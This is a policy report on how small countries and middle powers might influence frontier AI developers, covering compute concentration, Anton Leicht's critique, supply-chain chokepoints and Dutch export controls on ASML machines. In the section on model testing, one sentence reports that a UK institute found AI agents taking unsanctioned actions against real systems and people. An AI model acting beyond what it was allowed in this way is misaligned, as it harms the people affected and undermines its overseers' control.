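# How small countries can influence frontier AI development

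## Who builds frontier AI and what counts as influence over it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write, program, answer questions and work through long tasks, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. Most of the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek come next. People in nearly all other countries depend on models designed by foreign companies, and their governments have little authority over how those companies work. Some of these governments still want to influence how developers build, test and release their models.

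### How a frontier model comes about

The process starts with chips. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, which specialised chips run in parallel. Chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. These companies decide what to produce and whom to serve first, but the US government decides which foreign buyers need a licence. In 2025 it began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

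The chips go into data centres, which the developer often doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. Cloud companies and developers choose the sites, while the host country's authorities decide on building permits and grid connections. These decisions give a host government influence over the data centre but not, by themselves, over the models inside it.

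In training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer chooses the data, the scale and the behaviour to reward, and makes many of those choices well before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final runs.

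Training is the most important step to influence, because every product that runs on a model inherits its abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety training, but the images can appear in any country where the model is available.

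Developers then test the model's skills and its dangers, such as whether it can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some also let government bodies test it. The best known of these is the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The response to such findings is mostly up to the developer. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their own results.

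Developers also choose how to release their models, mainly through an API or as open weights. An API lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. If the weights are open, anyone can download and run the model, and downloaded copies cannot be recalled. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which developers offered 45 through an API; unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their safety claims.

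The final question is who may use the model. The developer sets prices and conditions, but its home government can overrule it. In June 2026, a US directive against foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

### How concentrated it is

American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, put California's share at $218 billion. The reported figure for China was $12.4 billion, but Brookings cautions that this leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true gap is smaller than 23-fold. Higher investment also does not guarantee a proportionate lead in performance. The same Next Web article, published in April, reported that American models led Chinese ones by less than three percentage points in measured performance.

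The US government's influence over AI developers comes mainly from law, above all export controls, rather than public spending. From 2013 to 2024 it put roughly $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants, by Stanford HAI's count, a fraction of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. A foreign government can't acquire this kind of legal power by spending.

Investment in AI companies is only part of the spending on AI. Brookings expected five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Newer totals are higher. After the third-quarter results, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' own guidance and got $720–740 billion for the four companies other than Oracle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put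 the total for those four and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion. For comparison, the EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven very large AI computing centres offers at most €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion of private money.

Counts of notable models show a similar but less clear-cut pattern. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Stanford HAI counts 50, 30 and five, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK. Both counts come from Epoch AI's database. They probably differ because Epoch's staff keep adding models retroactively and Stanford used a copy from February 2026. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier", because a model can qualify for its historical significance or because many papers cite it.

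Compute may be the most informative measure of who builds frontier AI, since nobody can train a frontier model without a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. In an earlier count of AI computing clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI found that even large, rich countries like Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles.

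Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. American companies therefore very likely own some of the chips located outside the United States as well.

### Small countries and middle powers

In this report, a small country is one that could not pay for a frontier AI developer alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which is more than Iceland's annual GDP. Switzerland or the Netherlands might be able to raise that much once, but it is roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 compute budget, and a government would have to keep up with that kind of growth. The term therefore covers states ranging from Iceland and Estonia to Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

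Other definitions of a small country are based on population or diplomatic custom. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped to found at the United Nations in 1992, has 108 members. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, worked with Rwanda to compile the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) for this group. Denmark, Switzerland, Lesotho and Suriname all contributed. These countries have little in common besides size, but they reported similar difficulties: too little money, data and expertise, and home markets too small to give them much say in how AI develops internationally.

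Most of the research covers middle powers rather than small countries. Middle powers are states or blocs below the United States and China that still have real economic or diplomatic weight, such as the UK, Japan, Canada or the EU. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on which countries qualify. Chatham House, a London policy institute, includes countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but aim to influence it anyway, so Estonia would qualify if it tried to. Schwab and colleagues include countries that host no frontier developer but have some leverage through their market, regional influence or lawmaking. Kenya and Nigeria meet this definition. France and Canada are borderline cases because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models, but with less than the 10²⁶ calculations that Schwab and colleagues use as the threshold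 for frontier AI.

The term "middle powers" is used loosely, so a recommendation addressed to them may rely on assets a small country doesn't have. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their strengths. Japan would contribute a robotics-model project with 44 investors and a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, South Korea its memory-chip industry, and Europe a continental market. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has nothing comparable of its own, although it has a vote in the EU.

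Findings about what middle powers cannot do usually apply even more strongly to smaller states. The UK nurtured DeepMind but could not keep it from being bought by Google, for around $500 million in 2014, according to Chatham House. A country with fewer investors and a smaller market would have had even fewer means of keeping it. Findings about what middle powers can do need more care. A country of five million can't repeat alone a success that depended on the size of a market or a budget, but it may be able to repeat one that depended on a single specialised company, a rare skill or a well-run public body. Switzerland and Singapore, for instance, have more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country in Stanford HAI's data, which is a real advantage in staffing an institute that needs fifty good people, but much less of one in building a rival to Google.

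### What counts as influence

A small country has influence when it causes a frontier developer, or the developer's government, to make a different decision than it otherwise would have. A summit speech doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a developer's promise to do what it had already planned. The change doesn't have to be a good one. A country whose cheap electricity lets a developer release a riskier model sooner has also had influence.

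Clear cases of influence are rare, so it helps to grade the outcomes that lead up to them. Suppose a country of six million people sets up a small institute that tests whether AI models give dangerous biological advice in languages other than English. Its work could produce outcomes at four levels of influence.

| Level | Invented example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Being present | The institute's director gets a seat at an international meeting of government testers. | The list of participants |
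| Agreed words | The closing statement includes the director's sentence that developers should test in several languages. | Earlier drafts, or accounts from other delegations |
| An adopted procedure | A developer adds the institute's test to the checks it runs before every release. | The developer's test reports from before and after |
| A changed decision about a model | The test reveals that a new model refuses a request in English but answers it in Finnish. The developer holds the model back for six weeks and retrains it. | Good reason to think that the developer would otherwise have released it on time |

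Attendance and agreed wording don't strictly meet the definition of influence, because no developer or government has yet decided anything differently. They are still worth recording because they can lead to influence, and because governments tend to present them as achievements. An adopted procedure is harder to judge. The company has changed how it works, and a test it runs on every model for years could matter more than a single six-week delay, but the test only adds paperwork if its results never change a release.

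At the top level, it is hard to know what would have happened anyway. If the developer's own staff had found the Finnish problem a week earlier, the same delay would have happened without the institute. Outsiders seldom learn such things, and the people who know often have reasons to share the credit generously or not at all. Most claims that a decision was changed will therefore be judgements of probability, and they deserve more trust when the developer has stated its reasons or treated a similar, untested model differently.

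A country also doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. If it controls a component that is essential to developers, it might change a decision without having signed any statements.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Governments often use "sovereignty" for several different ambitions. Chatham House describes sovereign AI as a country's ability to "influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests". A minister can announce a supercomputer, a school curriculum and a seat at a summit as parts of one sovereignty policy. It is better to separate three aims when judging results.

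Shaping development means changing what frontier developers build, how they test it and when they release it. Securing access means ensuring that a country's companies, hospitals and armed forces can use good models on tolerable terms. Estonia's economics ministry says in the IMDA playbook that small states often lack high-performance computing, which is mostly a problem of access. Coping with effects means acting at home, for example by retraining workers or setting rules for AI in schools and public offices. The playbook reports that Estonia trains 10% of its public employees each year.

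Success at one aim does little to guarantee success at another. Schwab and colleagues note that duties on those who develop a model and duties on those who deploy it cannot simply replace each other. A country may prepare its schools and offices well for AI without changing what abilities developers give the next model.

The aims can also conflict. A government that badly needs access has a reason not to annoy the company or country that supplies it. Skilled people are scarce, so an engineer hired to run a national computing centre is not available to test models. Sometimes the aims support each other, since an institute needs access to a model to test it, and a large customer can ask for safety terms in its contract. A ministry that buys a supercomputer so that its universities can run American or Chinese models gains access, which may be worth the money, but it gains influence only if a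 developer or its government then does something it would not otherwise have done.

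## Estimating what a small country's contribution adds

A national supercomputer looks small compared with the data centres that frontier developers use, and so does nearly everything else a small country could offer them. The relevant measure is the country's marginal contribution, which is the difference it makes given what everyone else already does. Sceptics think this difference is close to zero in frontier AI.

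### The marginality argument

In its strongest version the argument runs like this:

1. Frontier AI depends on compute, money, skilled people and data, which a few companies already buy or gather on an enormous scale.
2. A small country can supply only a tiny share of any of these.
3. Each further unit adds less than the one before, and if the country withheld its share, someone else would soon fill the gap.
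4. Developers and their home governments change a decision for an outsider only if the outsider can offer or withhold something that matters to them.
5. The officials, money and goodwill that the country would spend on shaping frontier AI could do more good in its own schools, hospitals and cyber defences.

A small country should expect to change almost nothing about how developers build, test and release frontier models, and should spend its effort at home.

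Without the claim about better uses at home, the list supports a prediction but not advice against trying. A country could accept the other claims and still try, since even a small chance of preventing a serious accident may justify a modest budget.

The argument works well for contributions like compute, where one country's share simply adds to everyone else's. People who reject it mostly think some contributions don't add up this way.

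### Leicht's case against trying to shape development

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 through a political argument. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He was writing for AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy organisations that worry mainly about catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. He thinks they have treated middle powers as a way to influence the United States. They promote laws that bind American developers, lobby governments to press Washington and Beijing, and seek signatories to a treaty.

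Leicht thinks these attempts are failing. He doubts that the EU would enforce its AI Act once enforcement seriously hurt a frontier developer, because the developer could ask the US government for help. Advocates have also campaigned at the United Nations for "red lines" that AI must not cross, but Leicht suspects that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI have never heard of these red lines. He credits the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with at least describing what success would take. In their plan, middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht considers the plan impossible to win support for, partly because each country in such an alliance would gain so much by defecting.

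He also expects the approach to get weaker. Rules from abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention. Mid-level officials settle the technical provisions, companies build their compliance around them, and by the time opposition forms, the rules are hard to remove. Leicht suggests the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded this way. AI has since become a matter of national power, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome such rules either.

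Advocacy in small countries can also do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports, and advocates who say openly that they want to constrain the United States from outside make ordinary treaties harder to negotiate. At home, these advocates are asking a government to use scarce bargaining power to benefit the whole world. Leicht thinks this loses them the credibility they would need when the same government writes its national AI strategy.

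He would rather see them work on deployment and resilience. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, describe the adoption of frontier AI by governments and economies as the race that middle powers can compete in and even lead. The January essay adds reasons that should appeal to people who care mainly about safety:

- Criminals may aim AI-assisted attacks at rich populations whose governments have prepared less than the American one.
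- A government that can't regulate the models has more reason to pay for defences, and other countries can benefit from those too.
- If American AI companies take over much of a country's work, its government can't tax and redistribute their profits as Washington could.
- Uneven access to new military technology could reopen old conflicts.

Most of this applies to small countries as well, and some of it more strongly. Leicht's earlier essay *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) used the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand for middle powers, which leaves out Switzerland, Singapore and Norway. If the EU can't keep a burdensome rule in force, a country of six million can't do so alone.

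But the evidence covers only some methods. Leicht's examples of failure are laws, treaties and threats, and he says little about government testing institutes or technical research, which developers may accept willingly. His claim that foreign regulation has hurt the safety cause in the United States is plausible, but it rests on his own reading of American politics rather than on polls or interviews. The loss of credibility also depends on the method, because a government laboratory that privately reports a model's flaw to the developer does not look much like a foreign regulator.

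### The replies, and what Leicht concedes

Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, makes the opposite case. It offered around $10 million for projects on how middle powers can help make AI safe, with a deadline in October 2026. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney, who drafted it, agree with Leicht about who holds the power, and expect that the first systems that can automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China. But they don't accept that everyone else is a bystander. Other countries run parts of the chip supply chain and can host data centres. They can also evaluate models independently, act as neutral parties when rivals need to verify an agreement, and supply talent and capable public bodies.

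Hazell and Delaney's call gives three examples of middle powers that have already helped. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at frontier developers, the UK founded an AI safety institute that other governments copied, and Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. These are real achievements, but none of them, as the call describes them, shows a developer making a different decision about a particular model. Singapore produced an agreed text, and the UK developed a procedure that mainly other governments adopted. The EU's rules affect developers most directly, but Leicht complains that they may add little to what California's law already requires. Singapore is also the only small country of the three, although the call names the Netherlands and Switzerland as other places of interest.

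Leicht is one of the call's six advisers. That doesn't mean he agrees with all of it, but his position is closer to the call's than the title of his January essay suggests. Near the end of the essay, he allows that middle powers "might once again affect AI development" from a position of strength, which they would have to reach by pursuing their own national interests. He also accepts that countries with important positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage today, though he calls using it economically suicidal.

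He went a little further in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He said that if several governments can withdraw compute or supplies, any single government or company has less room to make a reckless decision about a dangerous system. He admitted that he couldn't trace the steps from a data centre in Japan, for example, to a safer AI model. Anyone who funds such a data centre for the sake of safety is relying on those steps, and should ask for at least a sketch of them.

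Some of Leicht's critics don't really try to shape development either. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* responds to a later proposal of Leicht's by suggesting that middle powers first pool their chokepoints, the steps in the supply chain that few others can perform, and bargain for access to frontier models. That might well be wise, but it aims to secure access rather than to shape development.

### From hours of spending to hours of progress

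If a country with a GDP of $500 billion, roughly that of Norway, spent 0.1% of it on AI compute in one year, it would contribute $0.5 billion, a large sum for a research ministry. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the combined capital investment plans of five American companies for 2026 at up to $828 billion. SpaceX plans to spend the least of the five, up to $88 billion, which is still 176 times the country's contribution.

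$0.5 billion ÷ $828 billion ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

0.0006 × 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 5.3 hours

The companies therefore spend the country's yearly contribution in a little over five hours. The earlier Brookings figure of $700 billion, which covers a slightly different set of five companies, gives a share of 0.07%, or just over six hours. Some of the companies' money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so the country's share of the AI portion is somewhat larger, though it would still be tiny.

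A fixed contribution also shrinks quickly relative to company spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. If total spending kept growing at that rate, the same $0.5 billion would match about an hour and a half of spending two years later. Growth may slow before then. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies put more cash into capital investment that quarter than their operations generated.

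Hours of spending are not hours of progress, however. A common simplification is that AI capability grows with the logarithm of compute. Every doubling of compute then brings the same improvement, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Under that assumption, extra compute brings the next level of capability forward by:

head start = doubling time × log₂(1 + added compute ÷ existing compute)

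Growth of 84% a year means a doubling about every 13.6 months, or roughly 10,000 hours. If we use spending as a proxy for compute, the logarithm is 0.00087 and the head start is just under nine hours. Faster growth shortens the head start. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute budget to roughly triple in 2026, which means a doubling about every seven and a half months and a head start of just under five hours.

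Both results overstate the country's contribution. The formula treats the country's chips as part of one worldwide training effort, but a national computing centre would normally run its own, smaller jobs. It also leaves out the chips the companies bought in earlier years.

The country paid 0.06% of the total cost and got a roughly proportionate effect, so each dollar it spent achieved about as much as a dollar spent by the companies. But the effect was to speed up progress by a few hours, which won't make any developer test a model differently, and a government that worries about safety may not want faster progress at all.

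### Contributions that do not simply add up

Suppose that a $1 billion data centre can't run without a $1 million cooling part that only one factory makes. If another factory could learn to make the part in two weeks, the owner would lose only two weeks if the supply were cut off. If that would take three years, the owner will listen carefully to the government that licenses the factory's exports. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips as examples of strong positions in the real supply chain. A country of five million is more likely to have a single part or material than an industry on that scale, but the same reasoning applies.

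Neglected public goods are another exception. A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, so no company has much reason to pay for it. Tests of whether models give dangerous answers in smaller languages might be one. Under the logarithmic formula used for compute, a small country's money adds far more here. Adding $5 million to $828 billion achieves 0.000009 of a doubling. Adding it to a field in which the whole world spends $10 million (an invented figure) achieves 0.58 of a doubling, about 67,000 times as much. A doubling in one field isn't worth the same as a doubling in another, but the gap is so large that the neglected field could still be the better use of the money even if a doubling there were worth much less.

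Astralis Foundation's grants make sense only on this reasoning. Its whole $10 million would pay for about six minutes of the five companies' capital spending, but could fund dozens of small research projects. However, there may be nobody working in a field because nobody would use the results, so a country should ask developers whether they would run a test before paying to build it.

Thresholds can also give a small country more weight than its size suggests. Suppose it is one of eleven countries considering a common testing rule that takes effect once six adopt it. If each of the other ten has a 50% chance of joining, there is about a 25% chance that exactly five do, which leaves the small country to decide the result. If each is 90% likely to join, that chance drops to 0.15%, because the rule will almost certainly pass without the small country. A minister who claims that the country tipped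 the result needs evidence that the vote or negotiation was that close, not just that the country took part.

Some jobs need a party other than the United States or China. For example, neither can be the neutral inspector of an agreement between them, however much it spends. But neutrality alone adds little, since more than 180 other states could offer it. The inspector also needs technical skill and the trust of both governments, and a close American ally may not have China's trust.

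One exception is the weakest link, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983 using an island whose residents each maintain a stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so extra height elsewhere doesn't help. Similarly, if a developer keeps copies of a model's weights in data centres in five countries, a thief needs only one copy and will try the least secure site. Suppose the sites score 9, 9, 8, 8 and 3 out of 10 for security, and the small country hosts the site that scores 3.

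| Change | Sum of the scores | Security against a thief who picks the weakest site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 3 |
| The best site improves from 9 to 10 | 38 | 3 |
| The small country's site improves from 3 to 7 | 41 | 7 |

If security is measured as the sum of every host's effort, the small country's effort raises it by 11%. If it is measured by the weakest link, the same effort more than doubles it, and the richer hosts could not have raised it at all by spending more on their own sites. This is a good reason for the small country to guard its data centre well. However, it gives the country bargaining power only if the others can't do without that data centre, because otherwise the developer can remove its weights from the site.

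### A national model built alone

Many governments are tempted to respond to their dependence on foreign AI by building their own language model. One of the best examples is Switzerland's Apertus, a family of open models that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters (weights). Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which very few commercial developers do.

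Apertus has several benefits within Switzerland. Swiss researchers and engineers gained experience training a large model. A hospital or public office can run Apertus on its own machines, and its lawyers can check what the model was trained on. If a foreign supplier withdraws a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the US directive, Apertus users can keep using theirs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes a broader case for national strategies of this kind, and the June suspension strengthened that case.

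The model is nevertheless far from the frontier. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Schwab and colleagues set their threshold for frontier AI at 10²⁶, about sixteen times as much.

A much larger budget wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguished two ways of staying a few months behind the best models. A country can do all the research itself, which costs nearly as much as leading and never produces a model that customers prefer. Or it can copy what the leaders reveal, which stops working if they reveal less. Both depend on American chips, and probably on American coding tools. Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would take a pooled project of $500 billion over four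 years.

It is hard to name a release that an American developer delayed, changed or tested differently because of Apertus. American developers lose few customers to it and need nothing from it. Leicht makes the same point about countries: those that already have the best AI supply chain have little interest in a second-best one, but they have a reason to trade for products that complement frontier AI. Apertus's open training record could still have an indirect influence if researchers used it to discover how certain data makes a model dangerous, and developers changed their own training data as a result. That influence would come from the research rather than from having a national model.

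The government also does harm if it starts to protect the model. Rules that make public offices buy domestic AI can spread to private companies. Companies with weaker tools then fall behind foreign competitors and ask for protection themselves. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht thinks a country is likely enough to need frontier AI for at least some purposes that it shouldn't give up access. A sensible government can fund a model like Apertus for its research value and as a reserve, and let its hospitals and companies buy better models where they need them.

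### Four conditions for a credible niche

In AI Frontiers, Leicht advises middle powers to look for a niche, or to become so useful that others would lose too much by cutting them off. A country of five or ten million people can realistically reach a "position of strength" only through a niche. The exceptions to the marginality argument suggest four conditions for a credible niche.

**Few others can fill it.** This depends on how many others could do the job, not how many do it today. A country may be the only one that offers a certain test because nobody else has tried to.

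**Replacing it takes a long time.** If customers can replace a supplier in a month, its influence lasts only a month. Using that influence can also shorten it, because a customer who has been threatened once starts looking for alternatives. Leicht warns that none of these positions is permanent, since equipment becomes obsolete and rivals find ways around bottlenecks.

**The country controls the contribution in law and in fact.** A factory in a country may belong to foreign investors who can move production elsewhere. US export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so the US government may be able to restrict a sale between two other countries. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht urged governments to screen foreign takeovers now, before outside investors buy industrial bottlenecks whose owners don't yet understand their value.

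**Using it costs the country less than it gains.** This is probably the hardest condition for threats to meet. Suppose a country can halt the export of a part for six months at a cost of $1 billion, and hopes to win a concession worth $3 billion to it. If the threat works, the country pays nothing. If it fails, the country has to halt the exports or lose credibility. The threat is worth making only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of success. If the United States would retaliate with tariffs that cost another $2 billion, the chance has to be at least one in two.

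Safer AI is especially awkward to demand in such a bargain. If its benefits spread evenly over the world's population, a country of six million receives about 0.07% of them but bears the whole burden of making the threat. This supports Leicht's warning about asking governments to act against their narrow interests. It is also a reason to favour contributions that require little sacrifice and that nobody resents.

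The conditions give quite different results for a national language model, the hypothetical institute that tests models in smaller languages, and a hypothetical part that chip makers can get from only one factory.

| Condition | National language model | Language-testing institute | Part from a single factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few others can fill it | No. Better models are available. | Partly. Other countries have speakers of the language, but few have trained testers. | Yes. |
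| Replacing it takes long | No. Most users can switch quickly. | Perhaps. Skill and developers' trust take time to build. | Yes, if a rival needs years to copy it. |
| The country controls it | Mostly, but it needs foreign chips. | Only in part. The developer decides whether to give access before release. | Only if the government can license exports and US rules don't apply. |
| Using it costs less than it gains | At home, possibly. | Usually. The budget is small and retaliation unlikely. | Doubtful for a threat, better for a quiet bargain. |

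The institute may well have more influence in practice than the factory, because the institute's government can use it every week without frightening anyone. The factory could force a much bigger change, but its government would probably hesitate for years before trying.

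## Controlling an input that AI chips depend on

A country that controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain seems to escape the marginality argument, because production stops without what it supplies. Several economies far smaller than the United States and China are in this position. The best known is the Netherlands, where the government has repeatedly had to decide since 2018 who may buy the chipmaking machines built there.

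### From silicon to an AI chip

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. China produces the most raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses, according to Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*.

The chip factory coats the wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese companies make most of the advanced ones. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it delivered 48 of them in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026). ASML also dominates the market for the older deep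 ultraviolet (DUV) machines, though Japan's Nikon and Canon make some.

ASML relies in turn on German companies, including Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, and heise's *Lithography systems* reports that this dependence limits how fast ASML can raise output. ASML's most advanced machines go to a few chipmakers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Belgium contributes through imec, a research centre in Leuven where chipmakers and toolmakers try out production methods years before factories adopt them.

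| Step | Main holder | Share of supply | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Netherlands | All | Ten years or more |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV | Zeiss and Trumpf, Germany | All that ASML uses | Ten years or more |
| Making leading AI chips | TSMC, Taiwan | Almost all | About five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Most; the American company Micron makes most of the rest | Two to four years |
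| Light-sensitive chemicals | Several Japanese companies | Most of the advanced grades | Several years |
| Early research on production | imec, Belgium | No market share to measure | Several years, but current production would continue |

The times are rough judgements, because nobody has had to replace most of these suppliers. The estimate for EUV is based on how long ASML took. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019.

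Every economy in the table has more than ten million people, so a smaller country should look for a component it can control rather than a whole step in the chip supply chain.

### When a threat to stop supply is credible

Suppose a government threatens to halt exports of a part unless the buyer's side makes a concession. The outcome depends on who can bear the interruption longer, and two lines of arithmetic give a first estimate:

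holding time = value of the concession to the supplier ÷ (lost sales + retaliation, per month)

buyer's loss = loss per month × (holding time − months of stock)

The first line assumes that the supplier's government gives up once its losses equal what it hoped to gain. If the buyer could replace the supplier before then, the replacement time applies instead of the holding time. The threat is credible if the buyer would lose more by refusing than by conceding.

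In a hypothetical example, a small country has the only factory for a coating that chipmakers need. Its government wants American developers to let its testing institute examine every new model before release. The government values this access at $600 million, and the resulting delays would cost the American side $500 million.

| | Credible threat | Empty threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's lost sales per month | $20 million | $20 million |
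| Retaliation per month | $30 million | $280 million |
| Holding time | 600 ÷ 50 = 12 months | 600 ÷ 300 = 2 months |
| Buyer's stock | 1 month | 3 months |
| Time to replace the supplier | 24 months | 24 months |
| Buyer's loss per month without the coating | $400 million | $400 million |
| Buyer's total loss | 11 × 400 = $4.4 billion | Nothing |
| Cost of conceding | $500 million | $500 million |

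If the buyer can retaliate only mildly, it would be foolish to refuse the supplier's demands. If it can retaliate heavily and has a larger stockpile of the coating, the supplier gives up a month before the buyer runs out. The coating is equally hard to replace in both cases, so a government that knows only that it has a monopoly doesn't know whether it has any bargaining power.

The model also treats the buyer's side as one party, but a chipmaker in Taiwan would run short of the input, while a developer in California decides how to test its AI models. The small country would have to rely on the chipmaker's customers, or the US government, to pass the pressure on to the developer.

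### The Dutch controls on ASML machines

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules covered a foreign product if US-made components made up more than 25% of its value, but an audit found that the EUV machine was below that threshold.

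American officials therefore had to ask the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block it in June. When Rutte visited the White House in July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's export licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government didn't renew it. Reuters reported no American concession in return.

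The second round began in October 2022, when the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The policy could fail if Dutch and Japanese companies filled the gap. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the three governments reportedly reached a deal in January 2023. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the most advanced DUV machines would need an export licence too. The letter mentioned neither China nor the United States and gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

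EU rules on goods with both civilian and military uses mostly follow an internationally agreed list, but Article 9 lets any member state control further goods for reasons of public security or human rights, provided it notifies the European Commission. Estonia therefore has the same power as the Netherlands. In its letter, the Dutch government stretched "public security" to cover dependence and technological leadership, so a government worried about dangerous AI could probably make a similar case.

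China complained formally, and its ambassador told a Dutch newspaper that China "won't just swallow this". The licence requirement took effect in September 2023.

Later that year the United States extended its own rules to two older DUV models, so ASML needed US permission to ship these Dutch-made machines to China. In 2024 American officials also pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold there, as Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported. Servicing matters because Chinese chipmakers expose each layer of a chip several times to make more advanced chips than DUV machines usually produce. This technique requires frequent calibration, and ASML has the tools and knowledge to do it.

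In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for the two models. ASML (2024) announced that, under US rules, it would therefore apply to The Hague instead of Washington. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* adds that the government later extended the requirement to spare parts and software updates. In December 2024 the United States tightened its rules again but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which it expected to adopt related controls, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

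The Netherlands therefore obtained an exemption from an American rule and the right to decide on its own company's licences. Both are useful protections against American power, but neither gives the Netherlands a say in how American companies develop AI.

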